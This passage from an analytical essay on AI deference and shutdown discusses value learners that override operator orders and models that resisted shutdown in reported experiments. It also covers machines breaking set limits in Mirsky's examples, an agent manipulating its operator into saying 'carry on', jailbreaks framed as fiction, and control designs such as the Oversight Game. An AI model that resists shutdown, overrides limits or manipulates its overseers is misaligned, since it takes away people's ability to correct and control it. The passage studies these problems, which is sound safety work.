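When they left some features out of the robot's model, the ranking could reverse. Suppose the operator subtracts twice the disruption from the speed to judge a plan, but the agent measures only speed:

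| Plan | Speed | Disruption | Value to the operator | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Overnight | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

If earlier orders have taught the agent that she likes speed, it will treat an order for the overnight plan as a mistake and migrate the records during the day. That choice loses 1, while obeying the order would have earned 1. Further orders may not correct the agent, because it has no weight for disruption to revise.

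Irrelevant extra features did much less damage than missing ones. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still outperformed a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a value learner a model that is too complex rather than too simple. This complicates any attempt to make a machine safer by limiting what it represents about people, because a value learner whose model leaves out some human concerns will override orders that those concerns would have explained.

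The simulated value learner was also unaffected by a wrong assumption about how often the human makes mistakes. Changing that assumption multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number, so its ranking of the actions stays the same. The theoretically optimal robot can be affected because it starts with beliefs about the human's weights, and the assumed error rate determines how far her orders can change those beliefs. But the value learner's result depends on her mistakes following the model's formula, and Milli and colleagues concede that real people's mistakes don't.

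"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proposes the trial period that Carey criticised, in which the robot obeys while checking its model, as a way to detect missing features. Some set of weights should make almost any single order the best choice, so if the robot often can't find such weights, its model is probably missing something. In the simulations, a robot with a trial of ten orders did better than the ordinary value learner when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

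Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience while their models are poor, but should eventually decide for themselves when to obey. Someone still has to judge when the models are good enough for robots to make that decision.

### The cost of ignoring how long a run lasts

A design that makes an agent obey can make it less useful when nobody is trying to stop it. Thorstad raises this objection to Thornley's rule, which leaves an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin, and the agent can press a button to get a longer run that yields 10. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 10, while an agent trained to choose between the two lengths at random collects 5.5 on average.

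The designers' measure of usefulness doesn't register this loss, because it compares the agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length:

Usefulness = ½ × (1/1) + ½ × (10/10) = 1

If the longer run yields 1,000 coins, the agent loses 499.5 on average and still gets a perfect score. Thorstad points out that the number of coins lost can grow without limit. The loss can't exceed half of the possible total when there are only two lengths, but it could reach 90% if there were ten equally likely lengths and only the longest yielded any coins.

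Thorstad compares the agent to a man who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the agent does its best for each possible run length but ignores that it can change the length.

According to Thorstad, the designers know that their measure differs from what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, an earlier paper from the same project, argues that the difference is acceptable because a neutral agent won't spend resources resisting shutdown.

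In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this on four language models that could influence when they were shut down by giving something up. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5–20 percentage points lower with their method than with training on a conventional reward, and 17–27 points lower in a follow-up test where the models had little to gain from influencing shutdown. This is evidence that the training works outside grid worlds, but it doesn't answer the objection about performance.

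How much the rule hinders an agent in practice depends on who controls the length of its run. If the operator decides how long the migration lasts, the agent can't change the length and loses nothing by being neutral about it. It does lose something when extending its own run is part of the job, for example when it has to renew the lease on the server it runs on. The operator could make that decision instead, but this requires her attention, so the rule is mainly a drawback for agents that people want to leave unattended for long periods.

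### Forced, false and malicious orders

Deference also has a disadvantage when the order shouldn't have been given. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual driving. The car can prevent this with the kind of simple identity check described earlier.

An order is harder to handle when the right person gives it under duress. Suppose a thief forces the database operator to type "stop" so that the records of his fraud never reach the new system. Her login is genuine and the order is worded as usual. An agent that represents nothing about her mind can't notice that she is frightened. Its only protection is authentication, which shows who sent the order but not whether she sent it freely.

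An agent with a model of the person giving it orders might notice that a stop order was out of character, but acting on that suspicion would be risky. Suppose the person is forced to give one stop order in 10,000, and the agent recognises 90% of forced orders but also mistakes 1% of genuine ones for forced. If it ignored every order it suspected, it would disobey more than 100 genuine orders for each forced one it caught. A confident agent would also have an excuse for ignoring any order it disliked. Stopping as ordered and alerting a second person would be safer.

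Designers can provide some protection against coercion without modelling the operator. They could give her a second password that stops the agent and silently raises an alarm, or require two people to approve an order. Requiring two approvals would slow down an emergency stop, so it makes sense to require them only for orders that start something or change the agent's goals, and to let any authorised person stop the agent alone. In most jobs, a forced stop wastes some work, while a forced order to act could do almost any amount of damage. A ventilator is an exception, because stopping it could kill the patient.

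Value learning could help against an impostor whose orders don't fit the real operator's habits, but it offers no protection against a malicious principal. In an assistance game, the robot's payoff depends on what the human wants, so a robot that learns from a cruel person becomes good at helping with cruelty. Only values or limits from a source other than the principal would restrain it.

Mirsky proposes a different ideal, modelled on guide dogs. A guide dog learns to refuse the command "forward" if a car is coming, because keeping its handler safe takes priority over her immediate order. Mirsky wants AI teammates to be able to disobey in the same way, and argues that strict obedience limits what machines can contribute.

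A guide dog can refuse to cross a road without knowing why its handler wants to cross, because it can see the car. When it refuses, she stays where she is and can decide what to do next. A machine could likewise refuse dangerous orders to act while obeying every order to stop, so it could practice some intelligent disobedience and still defer to humans about shutdown.

Mirsky's examples for more autonomous machines are harder to reconcile with deference. A warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire, and a self-driving car exceeds its speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis. Both actions are defensible if the machine has read the situation correctly. But each machine overrides a limit that people set, and an overconfident machine would override it with less justification.

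Mirsky acknowledges that attackers could exploit a machine's ability to disobey. People already get language models to ignore safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction, and they might persuade a machine that its own safeguards were instructions it should disobey. Mirsky therefore recommends starting with clearly defined limits, ultimate control by human designers, and machines that fully share their teammates' objectives. The last condition excludes machines whose objectives differ from people's, which are the machines people most need to be deferential.

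### If the machine's values are good, and if they are bad

Supporters of deference can argue that it costs little if the machine's values are good and saves a great deal if they are bad. This reasoning would justify the priority that Anthropic's constitution gives to human oversight. Some invented numbers show how it works:

| | Machine has good values | Machine has bad values |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys orders to stop | 95 | 0 |
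| Acts on its own judgement | 100 | −1,000 |

Suppose a good machine that obeys loses 5 units of value because people sometimes stop good plans. A bad machine would do 1,000 units of harm, but if it obeys, it does none because people stop it in time. If q is the probability that the machine's values are bad, obedience loses an average of 5 × (1 − q) and prevents an average of 1,000 × q. It is therefore worth having if q is greater than 5/1,005, or about 0.5%, and few designers could be 99.5% sure that a machine's values were good.

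The argument depends heavily on the 0 in the table, which is correct only if people always notice a bad machine in time to order it to stop. If they noticed in only 1% of cases, the machine's obedience would save 10 instead of 1,000, and the threshold would rise from 0.5% to 33%.

The 0 is also right only if a machine with bad values would still obey. In the off-switch game, a programming error like the one in Carey's example can both give the robot the wrong goal and remove its reason to wait. Deference would then fail when people needed it, and both figures in the right-hand column would be −1,000. The argument is therefore much stronger for deference that doesn't depend on the machine's values, such as deference based on a fixed rule or an authority signal, than for deference that results from value learning.

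A broader duty to obey would do more harm. Suppose the machine obeyed every order, and there was a 1% chance that a malicious principal would use a good machine to do 1,000 units of harm. The 95 would fall to about 84, and the threshold would rise to about 1.6%. The possible harm is much smaller in ordinary tasks. Suppose following instructions literally is 10 units worse than acting on the machine's own interpretation when the machine understands people well, and 20 units better when it doesn't. Literal obedience is then better only if the chance of misunderstanding exceeds one third.

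Designers should use this argument before they run the machine, because the machine's own calculation may not support it. Even a machine with bad values could put the chance that its values are bad at only 0.1%. It would then calculate that obedience loses about 5 and prevents a loss of only 1.

### Dividing the work

Since stopping and ordinary work have such different thresholds, a designer might have the machine infer what people want when it carries out a task, but obey a bare signal when they stop or correct it.

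*The Oversight Game* separates proposing an action from deciding whether to ask the human about it. A trained agent proposes each action without further training. A control layer decides only whether to act or ask, while the human decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. If the control layer asks and the human oversees, she can replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

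The control layer learns from penalties rather than from what the human wants. In the grid world described earlier, the penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If we ignore any delay, consulting the human was therefore worthwhile whenever it removed more than a 0.4% risk of an unsafe action.

The paper also reports a test of the idea on 144 office and household tasks with incomplete instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked the human a question at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. A second language model played the human, so the result shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but it doesn't show how people would respond to the questions.

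*The Oversight Game* also gives an upper limit on how much these corrections can reduce performance on the original task. If each correction lowers what the agent would have achieved by at most ε, and a reward one step away is worth γ times as much as one now, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 10. It generally doesn't cover shutdown, because stopping a task halfway can reduce performance far more than any single correction.

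This design still lacks a stop signal that works without the agent's cooperation. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) keeps the choice between acting and asking, but makes the agent uncertain about the human's preferences and gives it private information about the quality of its proposals. This is more realistic, but the agent's estimate of what the human wants can then affect whether it consults her.

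*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues for a more complete combination. It proves that when the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants. It also argues that the robot must allow for pairs of options she can't rank.

Suppose the operator can't rank a fast migration with a short outage against a slow one without an outage. If a training form forces her to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An agent that assumes she prefers one will conclude that she chooses wrongly half the time. By the off-switch calculation with equal stakes, it would then act without her whenever it was more than 50% confident. If she could answer "I can't rank these", the agent wouldn't mistake her lack of a preference for unreliability.

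For shutdown, the paper ranks the instruction above the task, as Nayebi's design does, but without relying on finite weights. With finite weights, an agent facing a penalty of 100 for ignoring a stop order would still ignore it for a task worth 150. Under strict priority, no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. Thornley's theorem also rules out a fixed preference for running or for being off, so the agent's preference has to follow the instruction. If the human says "stop", the agent takes that as settling that she wants it to stop. The paper notes that this rule is hard to learn from data about people's preferences, so a designer would probably have to build it in.

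Current language models don't reliably give shutdown instructions this kind of priority. The paper reports that in Schlatter and colleagues' experiments, most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to outrank the user's messages.

Even if a model gives obedience top priority, its inferences about people could undermine that obedience. Suppose the database agent's top priority is to do what its operator says about stopping. It meets that priority equally well by stopping when she says "stop" or continuing when she says "carry on". But it also values completing the task, so it gains if she says "carry on". It could use what it has learned about her for ordinary tasks, including what reassures her, to get that answer.

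Indifference or incomplete preferences could remove the agent's incentive to seek that answer. *The Veto Variable* concedes that its argument for managing a human veto assumes an agent with complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to one built on Thornley's rule. Such an agent could use what it infers about people to choose between runs of the same length while having no preference about how long it runs. Thorstad's charge about performance would still apply to it.

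A separate shutdown module like the one Carey recommends should also decide whether a message counts as a stop order, so that the agent can't reinterpret what its operator typed. After stopping, the agent can still treat her order as evidence about what she wants and plan the next migration differently.
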